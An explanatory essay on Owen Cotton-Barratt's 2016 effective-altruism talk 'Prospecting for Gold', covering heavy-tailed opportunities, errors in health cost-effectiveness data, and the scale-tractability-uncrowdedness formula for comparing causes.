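# Prospecting for Gold: Owen Cotton-Barratt's method for choosing which causes to work on

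## The 2016 talk and the choice it is meant to help with

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. The Global Priorities Institute's *Foundational Issues in Effective Altruism* (2017), an undergraduate course at Oxford, treats it as a philosophy as well as a social movement. People in it give money, change careers and fund research, and they all have to decide early on what to work on. In effective altruism, a cause is a problem area that people could work on or fund, such as malaria or AI risk (the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe).

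*Introduction to Effective Altruism*, the syllabus for the Centre for Effective Altruism's introductory programme, says that people in the movement tend to favour splitting resources between problems, partly because nobody is certain which cause is best. It adds that they disagree about how to divide the resources.

A donor with $10,000 controls only where that money goes, on top of what others already spend on causes such as malaria. The marginal value of money or work is the good done by one more unit of it, given that existing spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cause has received $3 million, and that the first million saved 100 lives, the second 40 and the third 10. The average is 50 lives per million. If the pattern holds, the next million will save fewer than 10, so a donor who expected it to save 50 would greatly overestimate its effect.

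Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave a talk called *Prospecting for Gold* to help people make this choice. He compared a person looking for ways to do good to a prospector, and used the comparison to teach ideas from statistics and economics, such as why a few sites may hold most of the gold, why digging gets harder once people have picked up the loose nuggets, how to compare sites, and how a group of prospectors should divide the work. Little of this was new in 2016. Much of the economics is textbook material, and the method for comparing causes drew on models he had developed in 2014 and on a framework that people in the movement already used.

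Cotton-Barratt came to the subject from pure mathematics. In the podcast interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalls finishing an Oxford doctorate on the geometry of groups at about the time he began talking to people at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. He realised that he had been picking research questions because they fascinated him. Many other questions could fascinate him too, so he might as well use some of his freedom to pick ones whose answers mattered. He later became director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and by 2018 he was a research fellow at the institute.

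### Why gold, and why smallpox

In the talk, gold stands for whatever the listener values for its own sake. Cotton-Barratt gives the examples of making more people happy and well educated, averting suffering, and raising the odds that humanity reaches the stars, and he asks listeners to substitute their own answer. He uses one word for all of these because many of the steps for finding valuable things are the same whatever the valuable thing is. "If you have complex values, these would just keep pulling your attention," he explains in the version on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

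Talking about gold lets Cotton-Barratt avoid arguments about what counts as an achievement. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today and one who cares mainly about the next thousand years would soon have that argument if asked how many charities they would have to examine to learn what a typical charity achieves. If they were asked instead how many holes they would have to dig to learn how much gold lies under a valley, they could go straight to the statistics.

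Gold is a single substance, so any two lumps can be weighed on the same scale, but not everyone's values can be compared this way. A listener who cares about several things with no exchange rate between them, or who thinks that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong done to another, has more work to do before she can apply the tools. Cotton-Barratt briefly grants that what a person values may not be one particular thing, but doesn't pursue the point. He says more about another way the analogy fails, which is that a miner can see that he has dug up gold, while people trying to do good often have to infer the value they have produced and may have produced something that only looks valuable, like iron pyrite.

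Cotton-Barratt also stops being neutral about values at one point. When he discusses the order in which new technologies arrive, he warns the audience that he is going to start making assumptions, and supposes that they want as much value as possible over the long term. In the rest of the talk, only the method is neutral, so two people who value different things can follow the same steps correctly and choose different causes.

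Cotton-Barratt opens with the example of Viktor Zhdanov, a Ukrainian biologist he had learned about from William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. In 1958 Zhdanov, then the Soviet Union's deputy health minister, argued at the World Health Assembly that the world could eradicate smallpox, a disease that killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Cotton-Barratt describes him as "probably counterfactually responsible for saving tens of millions of lives". "Counterfactually" here means compared with what would have happened had Zhdanov not pushed for the programme. By one estimate, eradication has saved close to 200 million lives. Crediting Zhdanov with only some of them allows for the chance that somebody else would have started a campaign some years later.

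Cotton-Barratt uses Zhdanov to show that some people get far more gold than others, which raises the questions of what gave them the better opportunity and how to find another like it. One spectacular case is weak evidence, because Cotton-Barratt chose it knowing how the story ended, and many other officials may have pressed for campaigns that went nowhere. The example shows that enormous opportunities have existed, but it is much harder to say whether an outsider could have identified this one in 1957.

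Cotton-Barratt raises the question of where such opportunities lie but doesn't answer it. He says that others have discussed where the gold is and offered treasure maps, and that he will stick to the tools for locating it. This follows from the metaphor, since nobody can draw the map without first deciding what the gold is. He also explains at the end that the movement is still young and its members are looking for something invisible, so he would like the tools to be common knowledge before people rush off to somewhere without much gold.

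He does not keep to this strictly, because he also comments on a particular cause. He suggests, with several caveats, that climate change may be a poor choice for one more person to work on, since it already gets so much attention.

Before he finishes, he also says how confident he is in his claims. He considers it extremely likely that opportunities to do good are very unequal, though he is unsure how unequal. He calls diminishing returns, where each further unit of work achieves less than the one before, a robust pattern, but adds that some smart people he knows think he overstates it. His formula for comparing causes is correct as algebra. He says it is "less clear" whether it splits the problem into pieces that are easier to measure, though he thinks it does. He is most cautious about two ideas to do with time. The first is that protective technologies should come before dangerous ones,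 which he believes partly because people he respects believe it. The second is that people today should ask which tasks suit them better than they will suit people in the future. Nobody had yet pushed back on the second idea, which he takes as a sign that it had received little scrutiny.

### The recording, the transcript and the write-up

The better evidence places the talk at EAGxOxford 2016, although references often place it at that year's EA Global, the movement's main annual conference. The University of Virginia's catalogue entry for *Prospecting for Gold* gives the event as "EAGx 2016 Oxford", and Wiblin and Harris list the talk in their show notes as a keynote at EAGxOxford 2016. Local organisers put on EAGx conferences under the EA Global name, which probably explains the mix-up. The main conference had taken place months earlier, and Wiblin's *Transcript* (2017) is of a talk he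 gave there in August 2016. The catalogue entry and a bibliographic entry on Stafforini's website both give 18 November 2016 as the publication date of *Prospecting for Gold*, which may be the day Cotton-Barratt spoke or the day the talk went online.

The talk exists as a recording, a transcript on the Centre for Effective Altruism's website, and an edited text on the EA Forum that many people now read. Two forum users, velutvulpes and JJXWang, produced the Forum version because they found the Centre's transcripts hard to follow. They describe it in their introduction as "moderately edited for clarity", but one of them calls it "heavily edited" in the comments, which seems more accurate. For example, Cotton-Barratt mentions looking up a figure on the website of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, "in writing this article", a phrase he is unlikely to have used in a talk.

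Editing changed the argument in the passage that introduces Cotton-Barratt's formula for comparing causes. He takes the value of a little extra work and splits it into three factors by multiplying and dividing it by the same quantities. An early version of the write-up had him say that this step was justifiable only if the added terms cancelled out, and that he would argue that it was. Cotton-Barratt objected in the comments that the terms trivially cancel, and that he needed to defend a different claim, that the three factors are easier to understand or estimate than the original quantity. The transcribers rewrote the passage. The early version would have led readers to look for a flaw in the algebra, which has none, and to overlook the claim about the three factors, where the method could fail.

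He also told them their version "largely seems rather better". The write-up is therefore a fair guide to what he was content to have under his name, but not a reliable record of his exact words in Oxford.

### In handbooks and classrooms

The talk quickly became teaching material. In May 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism included it in a collection of essays and adapted conference talks for people new to the movement, released with the post *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018). The collection drew criticism. One commenter calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes, and others felt that the Centre was passing off its own priorities as everybody's. Another complaint was that the book gave too little space to comparative advantage, the idea that each person should take the task for which they give up least compared with others. Max Dalton, who had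 compiled the book with Stefan Schubert, replied that *Prospecting for Gold* and another piece by Cotton-Barratt both mentioned it, but conceded that the editors could have emphasised it more.

Other organisers also used the talk. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EA Reading List*, from around 2019, lists it second under core ideas, after a general introduction. At Brown University, Nick Whitaker and Emma Abele made it the first reading in the "Tools of EA" week of an accredited course in spring 2020. Their students had to explain why Cotton-Barratt chooses scale, tractability and uncrowdedness (roughly, how big a problem is, how easy it is to make progress on, and how few people already work on it). A few weeks later, the course applied the same criteria to politics and suggested that political campaigns often do well on scale but badly on the other two.

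Meanwhile the Centre was preparing a third edition of its handbook because, according to a reply under *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, the second had aimed at a slightly more advanced audience than was ideal. The new edition was online by 2021. Its chapter on differences in impact, *Part 2*, listed the talk as the last of three essential readings and described it as an overview of methods "with stick-figure illustrations". After a revision in 2022, *More to explore on 'Differences in Impact'* in the EA Handbook (2022) listed the talk as optional, with an estimated reading time of 55 minutes. The Centre for Effective Altruism's programme syllabus also lists it as optional. The talk's length may fully explain the change. The current version, *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, allows 130 minutes for the entire chapter, and the required pieces on how far charities differ take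 five or ten minutes each.

These lists are good evidence that many newcomers came across the talk. They are weaker evidence that people outside a small circle thought it important, because the handbooks and the programme syllabus all came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Cotton-Barratt had been director of research. The lists also don't show whether any readers then chose a different cause.

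An essayist on the EA Forum, complaining that hardly anyone was doing research to compare causes, cited the talk for one of its many ideas, that some causes do orders of magnitude more good than others. A reviewer of the forum version, who admitted to not having reread it, called it a nice visual introduction to some economics and to the theory of choosing causes, but found that it lacked "a single clear point" and thought it might work better cut into sections. The criticism seems right, and it also helps explain how the talk has been used. A talk that introduces ten concepts in an hour is unlikely to persuade anyone of one big thing, but it is very useful to a course organiser who needs those concepts introduced.

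Misha Yagudin described the talk's influence in similar terms in a September 2020 comment on *AMA* (Cotton-Barratt, 2020), a question-and-answer thread on the forum. Yagudin thought the talk had its impact by promoting an established way of thinking within the movement, roughly introductory economics plus the usual framework for comparing causes, and by giving local groups an excellent topic for discussion. This is one reader's impression, but it fits Cotton-Barratt's statement at the top of the thread that his contributions have often involved "clarifying or helping build more coherent versions" of ideas. The talk's separate effect is hard to isolate, because someone in the movement who weighs a cause by scale, tractability and uncrowdedness may have learned to do so from the talk or from any of several older sources.

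A person choosing a cause would use the talk's tools in roughly this order. First, she searches, deciding how widely to look and how far to trust a small sample when most of the value may lie in a few places. Then she compares the causes she has found by how much one more person or one more dollar would add to each. Finally, because other people have much the same aim, she works out with them who should do what, and when.

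## Searching when a few opportunities hold most of the value

Gold has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. Early in the talk, Cotton-Barratt points out that this makes the average hard to estimate from a small sample. Measuring five people gives a rough idea of average height, but five places picked at random will probably hold no gold, and if one of them happens to lie on a seam, the average comes out far too high. A company that wants more gold therefore has to find the seams. Sunlight isn't heavy-tailed, so a company that wants more solar power mostly needs more panels and can be fairly relaxed about where it puts them.

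Suppose a valley has 100 sites. Ninety hold 1 unit of gold each, nine hold 10, and one holds 1,000. The total is 1,180 units, the mean is 11.8, and the best site alone holds 85% of the gold. A prospector who digs five sites at random is very unlikely to get an average near the true mean. She will miss the best site 95% of the time, and 58% of the time she will find 1 unit at every site and conclude that the valley holds about a twelfth of its actual gold. If she does hit the best site, her average will be at least 200, about 17 times too high.

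The talk also points out that learning that something is at the 90th percentile can be disappointing. Before the prospector knows anything about a site, she should expect 11.8 units from it. If she then learns that it is one of the nine second-tier sites, her expectation drops to 10, even though the site beats 90 of the others. Most of the 11.8 came from the 1% chance that this was the best site, which she can now rule out. Cotton-Barratt rightly says that this needs a fairly extreme distribution. If the best site held 500 units, the mean would be 6.8, and the same news would raise her expectation.

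Statisticians have several slightly different definitions of "heavy-tailed". The most intuitive one in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, an annotated list on the EA Forum, is based on how far the values above a given level exceed it on average. If the tail is heavy, this average excess keeps growing as the level rises. Height doesn't have a heavy tail, because people taller than 190 cm exceed that height by a few centimetres on average, and people taller than 210 cm exceed that by even less. In the valley, sites with more than 1 unit exceed that level by 108 on average, and the only site with more than 10 exceeds that level by 990.

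Multiplying several factors together can produce such a tail. Cotton-Barratt treats the value of a project as roughly the product of how good the area is, how good the intervention is for that area, and how good the team is. If each factor can vary tenfold, projects can differ in value by a factor of 1,000, and very few will be near the top on all three. A brilliant team working on something unimportant may therefore not be worth funding.

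### The health data and their errors

Cotton-Barratt's main evidence that opportunities to do good are spread like gold is a chart of health interventions in poor countries. The data come from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2, 2006). Interventions in the chart's right-hand column do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as those in the left-hand column.

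The philosopher Toby Ord had already made these data famous within effective altruism. Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) compares 108 interventions by how many disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, they prevent per $1,000. A DALY is a year of life lost, or the equivalent in years lived with a disability. Ten years of deafness followed by death five years early, for example, comes to about 8.3 DALYs. The least effective intervention, surgery for an AIDS-related cancer, prevents 0.02 DALYs per $1,000, the median intervention prevents 5, and the most effective prevents 300. The same money does 15,000 times as much good when spent on the best intervention as on the worst, and 60 times as much as on the median. Ord warned that the true spread might be smaller, but calculated that the best intervention would still be 150 times as effective as the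 worst even if it were ten times less effective than estimated and the worst ten times more.

One of the best-looking estimates turned out to be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. DCP2 put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, which made it the second-best buy in the whole report. GiveWell corresponded with six scholars for months before it obtained the spreadsheet behind this figure, and it found five errors (*Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, 2011). Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from curing a single symptom, cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet assumed that about 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, but the correct figure was 0.23%. It also treated the impairment as nearly as bad as blindness, because a published table had swapped two severity weights.

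Correcting all five errors raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY. In Ord's units, deworming fell from about 293 DALYs per $1,000, close to the top of his range, to about 3, which is below the median. The people who made the estimate confirmed the major errors. GiveWell thought the corrected cost was too high, and its own best guess was $30 to $80 per DALY.

GiveWell had examined only the deworming estimates in depth, so this doesn't tell us how many of the others are wrong. But mistakes and lucky trial results are especially likely near the top of a ranking, because either can move an intervention up when it errs in the intervention's favour. Better measurements will usually make the top-ranked interventions look worse, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

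In *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a review for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd looked for other datasets with the same pattern. For each one, he compared the average of the top 2.5% of interventions with the median and the mean.

| Dataset | Top 2.5% compared with median | Top 2.5% compared with mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (DCP2) | 52 times | 11 times |
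| Health in poor countries (third edition, DCP3) | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social programmes, leaving out harmful ones | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in poorer countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Climate policies | 18 times | 8 times |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

Comparing with the mean is fairer, because somebody who picks an intervention at random can expect to get the mean. It makes the differences look far smaller than 10,000. But the top 2.5% can be at most 40 times better than the mean, even if they do all the good, so this measure could never detect a single site like the one in the valley.

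Todd thinks the best measurable interventions are really three to ten times as cost-effective as the mean, after allowing for regression to the mean and for opportunities that other funders have already taken. His best test case is insecticide-treated bednets, which DCP2 estimated would prevent 90 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 estimate of under $5,000 per life saved in some countries works out at about 6 DALYs per $1,000, one-fifteenth of DCP2's figure, though bednets were still among the most cost-effective options GiveWell knew of.

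Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates can make the tail look much fatter than it is. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, a post on the EA Forum, fits 93 interventions from DCP3 to a power law, a distribution whose tail gets fatter as a parameter called alpha gets smaller. The fit was good and gave an alpha of 1.11. In a pure power law with that alpha, the top 1% of interventions would do about 63% of the good. But the post's simulations show that with large errors, a true alpha of 1.8 would look like 1.11, and the top 1% would then do only about 13% of the good. A log-normal distribution, which has a thinner extreme tail, fitted the data just as well, so the post's title overstates the evidence for a power law.

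One well-known dataset, Eva Vivalt's on development programmes, seems to lack the heavy tail, with effects distributed almost like a bell curve. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Effectiveness: Gaussian?*, cited it when he accused the movement of exaggerating. Todd answers that the data measure effect sizes without regard to cost or to what the programme affects, so curing 20% of people of a cold would count the same as curing 20% of people of cancer. Vivalt's data are therefore not a counterexample, but they don't support a heavy tail either.

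Nearly all this evidence compares interventions, usually within one cause, but someone choosing a cause needs to know how much causes differ. Todd believes that they often differ a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and Cotton-Barratt also suspects that areas vary more than interventions do, but neither has a dataset for it. One hint comes from health, where even the top 2.5% of British public health interventions add fewer healthy years per pound than the average intervention in DCP2. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2025), written by researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, compared charities by the years of wellbeing they produce per dollar and found the best in its sample to be hundreds of times better than others. The institute now keeps an updated version of the review. Using one unit for every charity makes it easier to compare those with different aims, though the estimates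 for the top charities are again subject to regression to the mean.

### How much of the difference can a donor use?

In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*, Brian Tomasik distinguishes how effective charities turn out to be from how effective a donor can expect them to be beforehand. In his example, a thousand charities each buy a lottery ticket. One might turn out to be a million times more effective than the rest, but no donor could have known which. He guesses that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in expected value, and by less than about five times within a field.

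Tomasik mainly argues that charities do many things besides their main job, such as training staff, inspiring donors and improving research methods. He imagines one charity that scores 1,000 on its main effect and another that scores 1. On three side effects, the first scores 10, 40 and −20, and the second scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the first charity's apparent advantage shrinks from 1,000 times to about 147 times. People also move between causes. If 5% of the people a charity recruits for a useless cause later move to an important one, recruiting for the useless cause is worth about a twentieth as much as recruiting directly for the important one.

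All of this assumes that side effects add to the main effect. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a blog post written in reply, supposes that they multiply it. If total impact is the direct effect D times an indirect factor F, then the expected total is E[D] × E[F], and a charity with 1,000 times the direct effect has 1,000 times the total. The post justifies the product formula by the linearity of expectation, but the formula needs D and F to be uncorrelated, and the conclusion also needs F to be the same on average for both charities. Those are strong assumptions. Some side effects probably do scale with the main one, as when a very successful programme inspires many imitators, but others, like staff training, seem much closer to being additive. Tomasik's argument seems only to weaken the case for enormous differences within a field, and he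 still thinks donors should spend substantial resources on finding good charities.

Other donors also reduce the number of exceptional opportunities left. Cotton-Barratt compares this with ordinary markets, where people see others getting rich, copy them, and drive down profits through diminishing returns. If altruists were as good at finding the best opportunities, the remaining ones might not vary much in value. In the valley, once somebody else has emptied the best site, the other 99 average 1.8 units and the best of them holds 10. The ratio of the best site to the mean falls from 85 to about 5.5. Something similar has happened with childhood vaccination, which DCP2 listed among the best buys. The Gates Foundation and international agencies have since taken up nearly all of the opportunities.

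Cotton-Barratt doesn't think the altruistic market is efficient, but he isn't sure how inefficient it is. He hopes it will become more efficient as the movement grows, which would make his advice about seams less useful. Tomasik adds that the mechanism works poorly where donors want different things. Investors all measure profit in money, but a donor devoted to a cathedral won't switch to peace research just because the returns are higher there. Good opportunities are therefore more likely to remain where few other funders share the searcher's values.

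### The other tail

So far the worst site in the valley has held 1 unit, but interventions can also do harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea, in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few enormously good interventions are also reasons for expecting a few enormously harmful ones. They also describe how a good project can do harm by crowding out a better one. If a founder fails at an important goal that a more competent person would otherwise have achieved, the loss is as big as the success would have been.

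A single harmful site can greatly lower the average value of digging. Suppose that digging at one of the ninety poor sites causes a flood that destroys 1,000 units. The mean falls from 11.8 to about 1.8. If the flood destroys 1,200 units, the mean is negative, and a prospector who would dig at random would do better not to dig, even though 99 of the 100 sites are worth digging. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue similarly that neither a few prominent successes nor a long record of small ones is enough to show that a kind of charity does good overall. They also point out that stopping a disaster is itself an enormous opportunity, so people searching for the best opportunities should look for harmful projects to prevent.

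Todd's review contains some evidence for this tail. About 19% of the roughly 370 US social programmes did more harm than good, and the worst were much worse than the typical harmful one, though the average programme did good. Harm was rare in the health data, but 80,000 Hours notes that people rarely pay for a trial of something that looks hopeless, so those data probably leave out many bad ideas.

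### Fool's gold and the value of finding out

Cotton-Barratt thinks that trying lots of things and keeping whatever works is not enough to deal with this uncertainty, because nobody can take enough samples or measure the results well enough. The prospector would have to dig 50 random sites for an even chance of hitting the best one, and that assumes she can recognise gold when she sees it.

Suppose the prospector has only a test, which always flags the best site but also flags 5% of the other 99. A flagged site is then the best one only 17% of the time, because there are about five false alarms for each real find. The test is still very useful, because a flagged site holds about 170 units on average, against 11.8 for a random site. If she tests the whole valley, she will find about six flagged sites, and by digging them all she is certain to get the best.

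A second test with the same error rate would raise the 17% to 80%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Tests that rely on colour will all give the same false positive for iron pyrite, because it is yellow like gold. Similarly, a second report that takes its numbers from the DCP2 spreadsheet adds no evidence about deworming.

The talk does not calculate what a test is worth, but the philosopher Amanda Askell did so in her 2017 talk *The Moral Value of Information*. She starts with two coins. One has come up heads about half the time in a million flips, and nobody has ever flipped the other. You can reasonably give each a 50% chance of landing heads next, but five heads in a row should change your estimate only for the second. Askell calls the estimate for the first coin resilient. She argues that new information is usually worth more where beliefs are less resilient,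 so if two interventions look equally good, we should often fund the one with less evidence behind it.

Askell gives an example with drugs that cost $100 per patient. Two well-tested drugs each give five extra years of life on average. A new drug gives either two years or ten, with equal probability, so its average is six and a doctor would prescribe it. A $5,000 trial would show which is true. If the new drug gives ten years, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If it gives two, the doctor switches to an older drug and each patient gains three years. The trial therefore adds an average of 1.5 years per future patient. Spending the $5,000 on the new drug instead would treat 50 people and give them 300 years in total, so the trial matches that benefit after 200 patients. Askell puts the threshold at 2,000, but her own figures give 200.

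All of the trial's value comes from the chance that the doctor will switch. If a donor would fund the same charity whatever a trial found, the trial is worth nothing unless other people act on its results. Askell's recommendation is fairly modest. She wants people to count the value of information explicitly when they compare causes, and she thinks larger donors should probably spread their giving more widely to learn more.

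Failed attempts are also harder to interpret than a bad drug trial. If a project gets nowhere, the approach may be wrong, or the problem may be hard and the approach may need more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who pays to come up with new approaches to a problem and divides a fixed amount of effort among them, without knowing which could work. If she knows how hard the problem is, her best policy is to work on each approach up to a fixed limit, then abandon it for good.

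If she doesn't know how hard the problem is, she should return to approaches she has set aside. She tries one approach for a while, then puts equal effort into a second. If both fail, she works on the two together for a time before starting a third, and so on, with the limit on the effort she puts into each approach rising every round. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first failure becomes weaker evidence against the first approach. This effect can be tiny. In one of Wu's numerical examples, an approach that has failed for one unit of time has a 20.1% chance of being sound, which rises to 20.8% after a second approach has failed for just as long. The bigger reason for returning is that starting yet another approach has become less attractive.

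Wu also finds that if a hard problem is merely slow to solve, the searcher never stops looking for new approaches, but if it might be impossible, she eventually stops. The model covers approaches to one problem and a single breakthrough, so it doesn't show which cause to choose. It does suggest that a funder who drops an approach after one failure should keep the notes, because later failures elsewhere may make that approach worth another try.

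### Building the map together

No single prospector can test every site, and Cotton-Barratt treats the search as a joint project. He imagines people carrying puzzle pieces that belong to a map of where the gold is. Some pieces come from the wrong puzzle, so the group needs institutions that can fit the good ones together and discard the rest. He takes peer review, Wikipedia and Amazon reviews as models, but admits that each lets in bad information, such as psychology findings that don't replicate, vandalised articles and fake reviews. A central authority could keep out more of it, but he worries that it would also keep out new ideas.

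Cotton-Barratt advises people to notice why they believe something and to tell others the reason. Saying "I worked this out" is different from saying "Joe told me, and Joe is careful", although the first isn't always more reliable. He recalls thinking he had proved things and then finding a mistake. He grants that giving reasons slows conversation down, and he doesn't want to insist on it every time.

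His example is the claim that saving a life from malaria costs about $3,500. The movement believed it because researchers had run randomised trials and GiveWell's analysts had studied them. Cotton-Barratt believed it because people had told him the figure was on GiveWell's website, and he then checked the website himself to shorten this chain. Each retelling can introduce a mistake. If every link had a 5% chance of garbling the number, it would have a 23% chance of being wrong after five links. Figures also go out of date, and anyone still repeating $3,500 in 2022 would have needed to check it against GiveWell's newer estimates.

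Checking a figure against its published source doesn't always reveal an error. An article in *The Lancet*, several charity evaluators and GiveWell had cited DCP2's figures for deworming. The report does contain the $3.41 figure exactly as quoted, but the mistakes were in a spreadsheet that the report didn't include. A separate error, in the figure for treating schistosomiasis, another disease caused by worms, was easier to catch. One page of DCP2 gives the cost as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY, but page 46 has the correct range, $336 to $692.

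## Comparing causes by what one more person or dollar would add

Cotton-Barratt explains diminishing returns by describing a goldfield. The first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground. Once those are gone, others come with shovels and get less gold for each hour they work. When nobody can dig deeper by hand, only big teams with heavy machinery can reach the rest. In the same way, he thinks the first book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) matters much more than the 101st. He grants that returns sometimes increase, because an organisation can become more efficient as it grows, but he expects this to happen more often inside organisations than across a whole field. A charity may therefore be getting better at its work even while additional work in its field achieves less than before.

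Cotton-Barratt multiplies the values of area, intervention and team, so a weak team can waste much of a good intervention. Suppose ordinary work in an area does 10 units of good per $1,000. A charity picks an intervention three times as good as the usual one, but its team is half as effective as usual, so it does 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15 units per $1,000. With an ordinary team, it would do 30. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a funder might then look for somebody else to do the work, or help the team improve.

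He then splits the area's effectiveness into three further factors. Let V be the value achieved, S the share of the problem solved and W the amount of work done. A person choosing a cause wants to know dV/dW, the value that a little more work would add. Multiplying and dividing by the same quantities gives

dV/dW = (dV/dS) × (dS/(dW/W)) × (1/W)

The term dV/dS is scale, the good done by solving a further share of the problem. The middle term is tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in work would solve. The last term, 1/W, is uncrowdedness. One more worker increases a field of ten people by 10%, but a field of 1,000 by only 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt avoids the more common word "neglectedness" because some people use it to mean that a cause deserves more resources, whereas he means only that few people work on it.

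Because the factors multiply, a terrible score on one can rule a cause out. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't spend an hour helping a bee, even though it would be easy and nobody else is doing it. He wouldn't work on perpetual motion machines either, although they would be fantastic and hardly anybody is trying to build one.

### Marginal and absolute priority

Suppose that solving cause A would be worth 1,000 units of good and 1,000 people work on it, while solving cause B would be worth 100 units and ten people work on it. In both, each doubling of the workforce solves another 10 percentage points of the problem. Tractability is therefore 0.1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.144, for both causes. It is above 0.1 because the first people to join during a doubling achieve more than the last. One more worker adds 1,000 × 0.144 × 1/1,000, or about 0.14 units, in A, and 100 × 0.144 ×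 1/10, or about 1.4 units, in B. A newcomer does ten times as much good in B because it has a hundredth of A's workers but a tenth of its scale.

Most people should still work on A. If somebody could reassign all 1,010 workers, the best split would be about 918 in A and 92 in B. Moving those 82 people would lose about 12 units in A and gain about 32 in B. Moving more would reduce the total, because at that split one more worker adds the same amount to either cause. If nobody switches, the next 90 newcomers should join B, and after that ten should join A for every one who joins B.

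In the talk's terms, B has the higher marginal priority because extra work is worth more there now, while A has the higher absolute priority because the world should put more work into it in total. Cotton-Barratt recommends thinking about marginal priority when deciding what individuals or small groups should do, and usually about absolute priority when deciding what society should do.

His warning about working on climate change depends on this distinction. He says people should be sceptical of a claim as surprising as "climate change is not a high priority area", but explains that "high priority" can mean either that the world should spend a lot on a problem in total or that extra spending would achieve a lot. He illustrates this with two charts of made-up numbers. Climate change looks very big in the chart of what the world should spend, but can look quite different in the chart of what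 extra spending would achieve, because so much money already goes to the problem.

Climate change would then resemble cause A. Its low marginal priority would mean only that other causes are even shorter of resources, and the world may still be spending far too little on it. Cotton-Barratt also says the warning may not apply to someone with a much better way of making progress than is typical in the field. The formula's tractability term describes typical extra work, so it would underestimate that person's work. He gives no estimates for climate change, so the example explains the distinction well but gives little help in deciding whether to work on climate.

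### From informal criteria to a formula

The criteria are older than the formula. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed a way to choose causes for a new project called GiveWell Labs. He suggested listing all the causes one might work on and choosing by "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". He knew of no established philanthropist who did this explicitly. Of 82 foundations his team examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats.

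A year later the criteria included tractability. GiveWell (2013) was looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic money and presence relative to their importance, tractability and opportunities. Its staff planned to spend about 20 hours on a first look at each cause, asking what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. They expected to answer these questions by judgement and had no rule for weighing a good answer to one against a bad answer to another.

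Cotton-Barratt reached the same factors through the economics of research. In a December 2014 paper, he asked what an extra dollar of research is worth if somebody would probably solve the problem eventually. The dollar's main effect is then to bring the solution forward. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the amount spent so far, and an extra dollar has a k/z chance of producing the solution this year, that dollar is worth kB/z. Here B measures scale, k tractability and 1/z neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt wrote that he "did not set out to reproduce" the informal criteria, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound. That evidence seems fairly weak, because his assumption about how research succeeds already included the 1/z.

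Cotton-Barratt tried a version of the formula with rough numbers for nuclear fusion. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times the total so far. An extra dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22. If he had underestimated the difficulty by a factor of 100, so that spending had to reach 10,000 times the total so far, the answer would only halve, to about $11, because the formula uses the logarithm of that multiple.

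80,000 Hours adopted the precise definition of tractability, which it calls solvability, a few months after the talk. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), it replaced a qualitative score with the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it. The paper credits Cotton-Barratt's work in particular with helping. The framework is now usually called ITN, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The EA Forum's entry *ITN framework* (2022) credits Karnofsky with the original version and Cotton-Barratt with the quantitative one.

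80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses logarithmic scores, so people can add them instead of multiplying factors. Two more points mean a factor of ten. Suppose that solving a problem would save 10 million years of healthy life each year (10 points), that 1,000 people work on it full time (6 points), and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it (4 points). The total is 20, which 80,000 Hours translates as 100 years of healthy life per year from one more worker. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 10 million × 1% × 1/1,000 is 100.

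### Why each doubling might be worth the same

In the example of causes A and B, each doubling of work solved the same share of the problem. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt gave one argument for it in July 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considered problems that are completely solved once total effort reaches a threshold that nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. If the threshold lies between x and y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

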